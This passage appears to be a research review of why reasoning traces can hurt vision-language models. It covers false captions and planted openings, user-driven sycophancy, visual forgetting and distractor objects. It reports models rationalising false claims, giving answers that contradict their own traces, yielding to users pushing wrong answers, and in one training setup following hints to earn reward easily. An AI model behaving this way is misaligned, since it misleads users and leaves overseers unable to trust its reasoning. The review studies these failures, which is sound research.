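Zhao, Shah and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (ICML 2026), added false text in two places. In one condition, they put a false caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs", before the question. In the other, they began the model's reasoning trace with a similar false statement and let the model continue. They tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, on five sets of questions about counting and spatial relations.

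False captions and false openings both substantially reduced accuracy. Adding a disclaimer after the caption ("but I could be wrong") or the start of a correction after the opening ("but I think") recovered some of the lost accuracy. True captions and openings raised accuracy, but adding either phrase to them lowered it. The models evidently treat nearby text as evidence about the picture, which is often reasonable, but they are poor at detecting when the picture contradicts it. Adding the option "I'm not sure" didn't help. With false captions, the models chose it between 0.3 and 9.9 percent of the time, and average accuracy fell slightly.

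Some of the traces look like clear rationalisation. ViGoRL, one of the five models, was asked whether some books or some shelves were closer to the camera, after a caption that wrongly named the shelves. Its trace included the reasoning that the shelves took up more of the frame and stood further to the left, "indicating proximity", and it answered "shelves". When the caption carried a disclaimer, the trace still favoured the shelves, with their shadows as an additional reason, but the model correctly answered "books".

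So a trace can argue at length for the false claim without determining the answer. SpaceR, another of the five, continued from a planted statement that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture. It concluded that they were at the top, and then correctly answered "bottom right". Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer matched the conclusion of its trace. Many of the correct answers after a false opening did not. With false captions, correct answers that contradicted the trace made up roughly 10 to 15 percent of outputs. (Whether traces disclose what an answer was based on is a wider problem, which goes beyond false hints.)

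Most errors after a false caption came from models that took the caption at face value in both trace and answer, rather than arguing elaborately for it. Most correct answers followed traces that never mentioned the caption. Models sometimes corrected themselves without checking the image. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a model rejects a false opening because kites usually fly higher than volleyballs.

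Another test isolates the effect of reinforcement training more clearly because it includes the backbone. The models had to draw a box around a described object after receiving a hint that pointed to the wrong side of the picture. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the relative loss of overlap compared with no hint.

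| Model | Hint in the prompt | Hint as opening of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

Reasoning training made some models far easier to mislead but left VLAA-Thinker as easy to mislead as the backbone, so the training recipe evidently matters more than whether a model thinks. SpaceR and VLAA-Thinker suffered more from a false opening to the reasoning trace than from a false hint in the prompt, as one would expect if the trace drives the answer, but Video-R1 suffered more from the prompt. Video-R1 was also the weakest without any hint. It drew an acceptable box for 49.7 percent of descriptions, compared with 86.4 percent for the backbone, so its training may have damaged this skill in general.

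The hints are ambiguous. "This image features an object on the left side of the image" is true of most photographs, even when the described object is on the right. Treating the sentence as a pointer to the described object is still a reasonable inference about its purpose. Zhao and colleagues also found that Video-R1's boxes moved toward the false side 70 percent of the time. SpaceR's did so 57 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from random movement.

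Zhao and colleagues tested four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro) and found them much more robust than the open models on the counting and spatial questions. Their losses were smaller, and their traces agreed with their answers more often. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most robust. When a prompt claimed that a picture showed two cats, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the second as a reflection and answered "one", but it accepted a claim that a picture with four bananas had none. One closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the picture fit a false caption, which is as close to rationalisation as anything in the open models' traces.

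The test differed slightly between the two groups. Outsiders cannot write the opening of a closed model's reasoning trace, so Zhao and colleagues put the false reasoning in the prompt and told the model it had to continue from it. They also excluded cases where a closed model returned no answer. The result is still evidence against the idea that reasoning always makes a model easier to mislead, because all four closed models reason before answering.

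Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to see whether exposure to misleading text would help. They added a true or false caption, or a true or false opening to the reasoning, to 40 percent of the spatial and counting problems. The trained model came close to its normal accuracy when a caption was false, but improved less on false openings. They suspect that models are strongly conditioned to continue whatever reasoning they are given. The model's reasoning traces still became less consistent with its answers as training went on. Rewarding only correct answers with matching traces fixed this, but when combined with the added text, it taught the model to follow the true hints because that was an easy way to earn the reward.

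### Sycophancy with thinking on and off

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied sycophancy in the reasoning traces of five multimodal models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.2. They drew 462 questions from sets on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept the questions it first answered correctly and asked them again with a user pushing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer most often when the user simply stated it, 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 24 percent when the user expressed strong conviction. Sycophantic traces nearly always led to sycophantic answers, unlike in the open models with false openings.

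To test whether the reasoning trace caused the answer, Islam and colleagues used questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the trace with the one the same model had written before any pressure, left the user's claim in place, and asked only for the final answer. This corrected 79.2 percent of the sycophantic answers on the mathematics questions, but only 31.4 percent on the pathology questions.

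The first figure shows that the trace matters when the model has to derive an answer, although a correct trace also contains a conclusion the model can copy. The second is harder to explain as rationalisation. In more than two thirds of those cases, the model followed the user even with its own correct reasoning in context, so the user's claim could evidently influence the answer without any reasoning to justify it.

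The pathology questions also inflate the measured sycophancy. They are yes-or-no questions, and each model first got between 79 and 99 of the 150 right, when guessing would average 75. Many of those correct answers must have been lucky, and a model that guesses will often change its answer when asked again, whatever the user says. Following the user is also sensible for a model that barely beats chance, if it has reason to think the user knows more. But guessing cannot fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in during its reasoning on 95.7 percent of the pathology questions in the version where the user objects after the model's first answer.

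In that version, the model's earlier trace and answer remain in its context, and the effect differed between models. Averaged over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the claim came with the question. For Grok 4.2, the rate was much lower, at 11 percent compared with 37 percent. Trace length was not consistently related to sycophancy in either version. Most importantly, Islam and colleagues had no condition in which models answered directly, so their results show that sycophancy occurs throughout the traces of thinking models, but not that thinking increases it.

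*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) compares answers with thinking off and on. Its prompts included a statement that one of two shapes was slightly larger, followed by a question about which looked larger. On control images, where the statement was false and the side it named was random, Claude Sonnet picked the other side in 16 percent of its left-or-right answers, both with and without thinking.

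This is the most direct test of the hypothesis for false claims by a user, and it found no effect. But the test is weak and could have missed even a sizeable effect of thinking, because the 95 percent intervals run from about 4 to 33 percent and Sonnet wrote a trace in only 31 percent of the calls that allowed one. On pictures with an actual illusion, Sonnet's answers mostly matched the illusion rather than the false statement. When the question was neutral, its answers matched the illusion slightly more consistently in calls where it thought than in calls where it did not. Since thinking was optional, that difference may come from the pictures or prompts that led Sonnet to think.

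### Evidence that would establish rationalisation

A convincing test would run one hybrid model with thinking on and off, on the same pictures, with neutral, false and true prompts. If thinking leads the model to rationalise, it should increase trap answers in particular, and more so with false prompts than with neutral ones. The true prompts would reveal whether the model has merely learned to reject whatever the user says.

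Such a test needs many more questions than V-FAT has. Suppose exactly one of the two modes is correct on 15 percent of questions, and thinking lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points more with a false prompt than with a neutral one. The test would then need about 2,600 questions for each kind of prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, if the two sets of questions are independent.

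The researchers would also have to show that the model had read the detail it later denied. They could ask about it neutrally several times and keep only the pictures on which the model is right every time. A subtler method is to look at the model's output probabilities. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked the images in existing benchmarks and tested nine open models. In 28.1 percent of 9,000 cases, the model registered the blank and its output probabilities depended on the image, yet it still gave a made-up answer. Four fifths of those responses did not indicate that anything was missing. Hong and Quan call this behavior visual sycophancy, though no user had made a false claim, and they found that it was nearly absent in Qwen3-VL. A similar method, applied to false prompts with thinking on and off, could distinguish models that miss the evidence from those that register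 it but answer against it.

Finally, someone would have to test whether the argument misleads the model without pressure from the user. Islam and colleagues put an honest trace into a conversation with a pushy user. The reverse experiment would take a trace written under a false prompt, remove any mention of the user's claim, and place it after a neutral question about the same picture. The trace would be enough to cause the error if the model still gave the false answer, whereas a return to the correct answer would suggest that the user's claim had caused it. A control trace that states the false answer without arguing for it would show whether the reasons add anything, since models also tend to follow their own false statements.

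## Declining attention to the image as the trace grows

Visual forgetting is a rival to the rationalisation hypothesis that attributes errors to the length of a model's trace rather than to the arguments in it. On this account, a model attends less to the image as the trace grows and relies on its own text instead, which makes its answers less accurate. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) gave an early version of the argument, and training methods such as *Remember-R1* (2026), which rewards models for using visual evidence throughout the trace, still build on it. Many studies have measured the fall in attention, but it is much less clear whether that fall reduces accuracy.

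### How text dilutes attention

The image's share of attention falls partly because reasoning adds tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 1,000/1,100 of it, or 91 percent. After 4,000 more tokens of reasoning, the image would get 1,000/5,100, or 20 percent. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, write the general case as L_v / n_t, where L_v is the number of image tokens and n_t is the total number of tokens at step t. This share approaches zero as the trace grows.

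They add the condition that the model does not concentrate more and more on the image. But attention need not be spread evenly across tokens. To keep the image's share at 91 percent after those 4,000 extra tokens, the average image token would need 41 times the weight of the average text token. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores, a score advantage of about 3.7 would be enough. The share could also stay at 91 percent, however long the trace became, if the model attended only to the latest 100 text tokens.

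The image's share of attention can also fall faster when each text token gets more weight than each image token. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share is typically between 0 and 30 percent, far lower than if attention were spread evenly across tokens. Suppose each text token gets 20 times the weight of an image token. With 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image's share starts at 33 percent and falls to 12.5 percent after 250 more text tokens. So a steep fall over a short trace doesn't prove that the model has begun to treat the image differently.

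One way to separate dilution from a real change is to compare attention to the image with attention to the prompt text, which also stays the same length. New text takes attention from both, so dilution alone leaves the ratio between them unchanged. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) made this comparison for a model fine-tuned to read data points off charts. Attention to the image fell over the course of the output in all 50 real charts tested, but it fell relative to the prompt in only 38. That is well above the 25 expected if the ratio were equally likely to rise or fall, so this model's attention to the image did fall somewhat more than dilution alone would explain. Its outputs were long lists of data, though, and attention may change differently over a reasoning trace.

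### Measurements over a trace

Tian and colleagues published the best-known plot of this decline. They ran Vision-R1, a reasoning-trained model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one randomly chosen problem from the mathematics benchmark MathVerse. For every token the model wrote, they summed the attention on all image tokens and averaged the result over the layers. This average fell to a negligible level within the first 250 tokens, which cover nearly the whole response. This is only one example, but larger studies find a similar decline. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens on all four benchmarks tested and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising.

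*Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) found that the decline closely follows 1/t, where t is the generation step, and that it is strongest in layers 8 to 27. Dilution predicts this curve once the text is much longer than the image. The close fit is therefore evidence for dilution, and gives no reason to think that the model's attention also shifts away from the image for some other reason.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that attention to the image declines more severely on mathematics problems than on a task about differences between images. Symbolic reasoning may draw attention away from the diagram, but mathematics problems also tend to produce longer traces, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of trace length.

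*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that smaller models attended to the image only intermittently during the trace, with a sharp peak when they wrote the answer. Larger models divided their attention to the image more evenly between trace and answer. The late peak is the opposite of what we would expect if models forgot the image as the trace grew, yet the models that attended to the image mainly at the end tended to do worse with a reasoning trace.

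Liu and colleagues asked whether reasoning-trained models attend less to the image than non-reasoning models. In their plots, the reasoning model gave little attention to image tokens, especially in deeper layers, and more to the tokens of the user's instruction. The non-reasoning model's attention to the image stayed fairly high and stable from the early to the middle layers. Dilution alone should not produce this shift toward the instruction, because the instruction also has a fixed length and its share should fall along with the image's. However, the two models have different weights, and the paper gives no figures for the size of the shift.

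Liu and colleagues then lengthened a reasoning model's traces. They took the average difference between the model's internal vectors in long and short traces and added a multiple of it to the vectors at every layer. With the longer traces, attention moved further from the image to the instruction. When asked whether a picture contained a grey wall, the model answered correctly after a trace of normal length but not after the longer one. Because the model computes attention from the vectors they altered, the change may have shifted attention directly, regardless of trace length.

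A Princeton senior thesis, *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), found nearly the reverse in Qwen3-VL. At both 8 and 30 billion parameters, the Thinking variant attended more to the image than the Instruct variant did, and most of that attention came during the reasoning. This shows that reasoning training doesn't necessarily lower visual attention. It doesn't overturn the result of Liu and colleagues, because the thesis used rendered scenes and driving questions and compared models from only one family.

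### Showing the image again and adding reminders

Attention curves cannot show what causes a loss of accuracy, so Tian and colleagues also intervened. If models fail because they attend less to the image, directing their attention back to it should help. The researchers tried two ways of doing this, each at four roughly evenly spaced points in the trace. They placed these points at commas, full stops or line breaks to avoid splitting phrases.

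"Visual replay" showed the image again in a new user message, at a lower resolution to save computation and avoid exceeding the model's context length. The "focus prompt" condition inserted a short reminder, such as "I have to look back", into the model's own text, picked at random from three wordings. Attention to the image jumped immediately after both insertions. In slides on the work, Tian reports that attention then resumed its decline.

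The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | With reminders | With the image shown again |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 51.7 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.7 |

Showing the image again raised the two models' scores by 1.5 and 1.3 points, and the reminders raised each model's score by 0.6 points. These gains are small, but both interventions improved both models on all ten benchmarks. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for VLAA-Thinker on MMStar, whose questions are meant to require the image.

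Tian and colleagues' evidence suggests that forgetting accounts for only a small part of Vision-R1's misperception, although they conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning. They had GPT-5 classify the model's mistakes on four of the benchmarks, and it attributed 55 percent of them to misperceiving the image. The model got about 47 percent of the questions wrong, so misperception accounted for roughly 26 points of lost accuracy. Showing the image again raised its average on the same benchmarks by 1.25 points, about a twentieth of that loss. Replay at reduced resolution may be a weak remedy, so this gain could understate the effect of forgetting.

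The gain from replay could also have a cause unrelated to forgetting. In most of these models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The original image tokens usually precede the question, so the language model processes them without information from it. A second copy comes after the question and part of the reasoning, so the model can use both when it processes the image again.

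The reminders add no visual information, so some of their benefit could also come from interrupting the model and prompting it to check its work in general. Tian and colleagues report no condition in which they inserted an unrelated image or a neutral sentence at the same four points.

Tian and colleagues also tested perception along the trace more directly. They had GPT-5 write short claims about each image without seeing the question, half of them true and half false. They then cut the trace at various points, added a claim, and asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it was true. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell as the cut moved later in the trace, eventually to near 50 percent, the level of random guessing.

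A score of 50 percent on a balanced set may mean that the model forgot the image, but a model that answered "yes" to everything would score the same. The claims also interrupted a trace about something else, and the model wasn't told to expect them. It may therefore have become worse at switching tasks as the trace grew, rather than worse at seeing. Inserting yes-or-no questions about plain facts that don't depend on the image at the same points would have shown whether task switching was the problem.

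### Filler text and a second look after short traces

Zhang tested the hypothesis by adding text without reasoning. If the amount of text itself harms accuracy, irrelevant text should harm it too. For each of 2,850 two-way spatial questions, Zhang replaced the model's trace with neutral sentences about the history of paper making, cut to the trace's length in tokens. Only the version that closes the model's turn after the filler is useful here, because it avoids the shift in option-letter preference described earlier.

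In a separate condition, Zhang kept the real trace, closed the turn, and showed the image again at the start of the next turn. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | Direct answering | Filler, closed turn | Reasoning trace | Trace, then image again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 88.7 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
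| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 74.1 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 | 74.4 | 72.8 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8 | 92.8 | 91.4 | not run |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

The filler changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.7 points, while a real trace lowered it by up to 9.2 points. Closing the turn does not explain the difference, because closing it after a real trace changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Showing the image again or repeating the question recovered at most 0.8 points, and doing both recovered at most 1.5.

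These results are hard to explain if forgetting caused the losses. Writing a trace lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 8.8 points, while the same amount of filler lowered it by only 0.5. Showing the model the image again recovered only 0.5 points. Zhang instead attributes the losses to what the models write about the scene, and a later section describes this three-stage account.

The filler test has its own weakness. A model can easily ignore sentences about paper making, so they may take less attention from the image than relevant reasoning of the same length. A stricter test would measure attention under both conditions. The second look avoids this weakness by giving the model a fresh copy of the image right before the answer.

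The losses also varied by task. Much of the average loss came from 500 computer-drawn scenes of two shapes, which overlapped in most scenes. Without those scenes, only three of the eight models did significantly worse with a trace, and one did significantly better. The controls are thus mainly evidence about one kind of spatial judgement, and weaker evidence about charts or mathematics.

### Whether trace length reconciles the results

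The two studies probably don't differ just because Zhang's traces were too short for forgetting to set in. Zhang's seven models without reasoning training wrote between 51 and 218 tokens on average, but the traces that Tian and colleagues studied were not much longer. R1-OneVision averaged 265 tokens and Vision-R1 averaged 291 over six benchmarks. Zhang also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which averaged 307 tokens, and filler of that length left its accuracy unchanged at 92.8 percent. However, Zhang did not show this model the image again after its trace, so the study lacks the closest match to Tian and colleagues' replay experiment.

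Neither study tested replay on very long traces, where attention to the image should be diluted most. If attention is spread evenly across 1,000 image tokens, 100 prompt tokens and the trace, a 300-token trace lowers the image's share only from 91 to 71 percent. Forgetting could be harmless at 300 tokens but serious at 4,000, and these experiments would not detect it.

Timing is a more promising explanation. Tian and colleagues showed the image again while the model was still reasoning, so it could correct a misreading before building on it. Zhang showed it only after the trace was complete, when the model already had any false statements in the trace to follow. The tasks also differ. A chart or geometry problem may require several separate readings of the image, and a second look can help with the later ones. A question about which of two shapes is in front requires only one.

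The numbers conflict less than the conclusions. Both gains are small, at 1.3 to 1.5 points from four looks and 0 to 0.8 from one look, but the researchers were trying to explain losses of very different sizes. For Tian and colleagues, the loss was a little over 2 points late in the trace on two benchmarks, and 1.5 points is a large share of that. For Zhang, the losses were as large as 9.2 points, and a second look hardly reduced them. Forgetting may well cause a small loss late in some traces, while something else causes the larger losses on spatial questions.

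### Attention weights and use of the image

Attention to the image is an imprecise measure of how much the model uses it, though both sides of this dispute often treat it as a reliable one. An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector the model takes, not what that vector contains or whether later layers use it. According to *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), visual information can also reach the answer through the vectors at text positions, which absorb it during a brief early period of attention to the image.

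Measuring how much the image still changes the model's output comes closer to the definition of grounding than measuring attention weights does. According to *ReGround* (2026), earlier work on a method called M3ID found that the mutual information between the image and each new token, given the text so far, decreases as the output grows. But this mutual information would also decrease in a model that forgets nothing. Once a trace correctly states that an angle is 40 degrees, the next line of algebra follows from the text, and the image adds little information.

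The same problem affects tests that remove the image partway through. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting* concludes from such a test that models rely too heavily on their own text after about half of the reasoning. But a model that had already taken what it needed from the image would perform just as well without it in the second half. The model could also answer 30.9 percent of the questions on MathVista, the benchmark the paper cites, from the prompt text alone.

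The evidence linking low attention to errors is mixed. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that attention to the image fell during long outputs in every model tested, and that lower attention was associated with hallucination. But attention is lowest toward the end of an output, where errors may accumulate for other reasons. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* removed this confound by comparing correct and incorrect data points at the same position in the output. Image attention differed between the two groups by only 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

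The Princeton thesis found that answers with more attention to the image were more often correct. But words describing things not in the picture often had at least as much attention on the image as the words around them. Directly increasing attention to the image has not helped much. When Tian and colleagues rewarded a model simply for attending to the image, its average accuracy rose by 0.2 points, compared with 4.4 when they rewarded it for judging claims about the image correctly.

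Blocking attention to the image is more informative than measuring it, because it shows how answers change without the visual information. Zhang prevented every text position from attending to the image and counted how many answers changed on questions about overlapping shapes. When models answered directly, 26.6 to 53.9 percent of answers changed, depending on the model. When each model already had its own trace, with the concluding sentence removed, only 2.1 to 9.0 percent changed.

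The block also covered the trace positions, so their vectors could not carry hidden visual information to the answer. The written words alone were nearly sufficient. In this sense, the models had stopped using the image, consistent with the forgetting hypothesis. But this happened after traces of a few hundred tokens at most, and filler of the same length did not cause comparable losses. The trace's description of the image mattered far more than its length.

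## Attention to the wrong regions and to distracting details

According to the attention dispersion hypothesis, reasoning spreads a model's visual attention over the whole scene, and irrelevant details then enter the reasoning trace and lead to a wrong answer. Unlike visual forgetting, dispersion can occur without an overall fall in attention to the image. It could also explain why showing the image again helps so little, since a model that attends to the wrong region of the first copy may do the same with the second.

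### Where models attend under three prompts

The hypothesis comes from Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*. They tested seven models on 1,450 questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs. They used a direct prompt to request the answer, a reasoning prompt to elicit step-by-step thinking, and a region-guided prompt to steer the model toward the part of the picture relevant to the question.

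They measured focus with a ratio:

(average attention per token in the relevant region) / (average attention per token in the whole image)

The relevant region is a box marking where the answer appears. If the box covers 20 of 1,000 image tokens (2 percent) and receives 10 percent of the attention on the image, the ratio of its attention share to its token share is 5. The ratio stays at 5 if attention to every image token halves, so it distinguishes misdirected attention from an overall decline in attention to the image.

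The ratio and accuracy were both lowest with the reasoning prompt, higher with the direct prompt and highest with the region-guided prompt. The paper presents these differences in charts, so their exact size is hard to read.

However, Peng and colleagues computed the ratio at the last token of the question, before the model wrote any of its trace. Their result shows that a request for reasoning changes where a model attends at the outset, but not that attention drifts from the relevant region as the trace grows. Starting with a broad view makes sense when describing a scene step by step, and the model might still focus on the right region later.

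In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tracked attention along the reasoning trace. They marked the relevant regions in 900 images and tested three thinking models. Between the start of the trace and the end of the answer, average attention to those regions fell by 53 to 91 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. But they measured it as a share of all attention, so it would fall with attention to the whole image even if the model kept focusing on the same parts of the image. The drop therefore isn't evidence that attention moved to the wrong regions.

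### Attention when the answer is wrong

Peng and colleagues also found a higher ratio for correct answers than for wrong ones in every model. Misdirected attention could cause the errors, but the difference could also arise because large, clear lettering may both attract attention and be easier to read.

An earlier study of the same benchmark, *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, suggests that the problem is legibility. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) found that models attended about equally strongly to the correct region whether their answers were right or wrong. To measure this, they divided the attention for each question by the attention the model gave when asked for a general description, which removes some of the effect of conspicuous objects. They then compared the correct box with other boxes of the same size. Adding an enlarged crop of the correct region to the input raised GPT-4o's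 accuracy on the smallest text from 65.8 to 75.6 percent. The open models in that study are older than most of those Peng and colleagues used, although both groups tested LLaVA-1.5.

Attention to the relevant region also varies by layer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deep layers attended more to the relevant evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. By contrast, *ConFoThinking* (2026) reports that when models wrote incorrect coordinates for a region, earlier layers, where visual and textual information combine, favoured the correct region, while attention in late layers could drift to the wrong one. Misdirected attention therefore can't explain every error, and averaging attention over all layers may hide it where it does occur.

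### Reweighting attention while the model writes

Peng and colleagues used their analysis to build Visual Region-Guided Attention, a remedy that requires no training. It works on individual attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer.

For every head, they computed R, the average attention on an image token divided by the average attention on any token. They also computed the entropy of the head's attention within the image:

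H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of the head's image attention that falls on image token i. Attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9, and attention spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0.

In all five models tested, heads that attended more to the image (higher R) also tended to spread that attention more widely (higher H), with average correlation coefficients between 0.92 and 0.99. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that effective visual heads are both attentive to the image and concentrated on a small part of it. Such heads exist, but they are exceptions to the trend. Because the fitted lines pass close to the origin, H/R is similar for most heads, and an unusually low value identifies the exceptions. The correlation compares heads with one another, so it doesn't show how a model's focus changes when its total visual attention falls.

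The remedy has four steps:

1. Select heads with high R and low H/R as the visual heads, and average their attention maps.
2. Find heads in the early layers that attend little and diffusely to the image. Subtract a multiple of their average map, because many heads attend to the same uninformative tokens whatever the question is.
3. Mark the image tokens whose remaining attention exceeds a threshold as relevant to the question.
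4. While the model writes, multiply the visual heads' attention to those tokens by 1 + γ, where γ sets the strength of the boost, and rescale the weights to keep the total unchanged.

To check the selection, Peng and colleagues blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image. Blocking five of the 16 heads in each layer lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 86.9 to 40.5 percent, while blocking five random heads per layer left it at 87.0 percent. The chosen heads therefore carry visual information that the model needs. But the experiment did not include heads chosen only for high total attention, so it doesn't show that the chosen heads are important because their attention is concentrated.

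The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the remedy. HaloQuest and HallusionBench both test for hallucination.

| Model | HaloQuest | HallusionBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.8 → 54.5 | 55.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.9 → 59.0 | 53.4 → 55.4 | 49.8 → 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 74.0 | 54.2 → 55.9 | 48.5 → 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.2 → 68.1 | 68.6 → 69.4 | 66.1 → 67.1 |

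Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve cases. The average gain across all twelve was 1.2 points, or 0.7 without the 7.3-point gain on HaloQuest. The remedy sometimes changed the text more than the answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on HaloQuest, a rating of irrelevant content fell from 0.60 to 0.41 while accuracy barely changed. The comparison has no direct-answering condition, so it doesn't show how much of the loss from reasoning the remedy recovers.

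Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, instead weakened attention to the relevant region. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered 14 of 100 questions correctly with that attention intact, 10 with it cut to a tenth, and 3 with it removed. A model evidently needs some attention on the right region, but the difference between 14 and 10 could easily be noise.

### Adding distracting objects

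Adding a distraction to an otherwise unchanged picture tests more directly whether irrelevant details cause errors. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (first released as *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*). They started with 4,050 photographs of a single clear object and asked models to choose its category from nine options, such as bird, fish or vehicle. They then added one to four further objects to the photographs. Pasting the objects in had led models to remark that the photographs might be composites, so they used Google's image editor Gemini 2.5 Flash Image instead and had people check the results.

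An inserted object could fit the correct category (a birdcage next to a bird), suggest another one (a birdcage next to a vehicle), or be unrelated to all nine categories (a television). A second set consisted of geometry problems with extra diagrams, tables or handwritten formulas around the figures, or irrelevant sentences in the questions.

Objects that suggested another category reduced accuracy most, while those that fitted the correct category reduced it only slightly. In a separate set with one inserted object, accuracy fell as the object grew from small to large, from 96.1 to 94.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 92.9 to 88.3 percent for R1-OneVision.

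When Bae and colleagues sampled 64 answers per image from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the reasoning traces got slightly shorter with more visual distractors, averaging 397 tokens with one distractor and 361 with four. When the question contained irrelevant sentences, the traces got longer and accuracy fell, as earlier work had found for text-only models.

Some of the errors come from an ambiguous prompt. It asked for the category of "the main object", which could arguably be a large inserted object. In one example, a photograph showed a ray, which is a fish, next to an inserted tire. The model misidentified the ray as a sea slug in its trace, described the tire as more prominent, and answered "vehicle".

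### Counting the attributes in the trace

Bae and colleagues conjecture that the answer depends on how many of the attributes named in the trace belong to distractors. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to extract these attributes and computed the share that belonged to distractors. In one trace about a ceramic musical instrument next to a fishing rod, two attributes belonged to the instrument and three to the distractor, a share of 60 percent, and the model answered "fish". Across the dataset, accuracy was above 97 percent when the share was below 20 percent, and close to zero when it exceeded 50 percent.

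This correlation partly results from how the share is measured. Category names also count under the extraction instructions, so a trace that repeats the conclusion "fish" gets a high share for that reason alone. Poor recognition could also produce both the high share and the error, because a model that doesn't recognise the instrument has little to write about it.

To test whether the words in the trace affect the answer, the researchers blocked the answer tokens from attending to the distractor attributes in the trace, and accuracy rose. When they blocked attention to the correct object's attributes instead, accuracy fell. The written words therefore do influence the answer. But if the blocked words included category names, the intervention may have hidden the trace's conclusion from the model rather than the evidence for it.

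Bae and colleagues also tested a remedy consistent with the conjecture. They told models to identify the main object first and reason only from its visual attributes. This prompt lowered the share of distractor attributes and raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the photographs with inserted objects.

### Reasoning-trained models and their bases

These findings don't show that reasoning makes distraction worse, because a model that answers directly might be just as distracted. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning-trained models with similar ordinary models. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, contains 506 mathematics and general-knowledge problems with pictures to which an image generator added true but irrelevant information. People checked that the additions didn't change the correct answers.

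Adding distracting details to the pictures lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.2 points and the Thinking variant's by 4.0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Despite its larger drop, one of the five, MMR1, still scored higher than its base on the altered pictures, with 75.3 percent compared with 73.7.

When the same 506 pictures were degraded with blur, noise and similar damage, reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as their base models did, so general fragility does not explain the difference. Sampling error is a bigger concern. The gap between the two Qwen3-VL variants is 14 questions, and the other five comparisons share one base model, so if that model scored high by chance, all five would be skewed.

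Sun and colleagues also found that models mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned it in 68 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of correct ones. The difference was smaller for the Instruct variant, at 51 and 35 percent. The researchers gave all models the same open-ended prompt and did not ask the base models for short answers. The Instruct variant evidently wrote out some reasoning too, so the comparison is mainly between two kinds of training.

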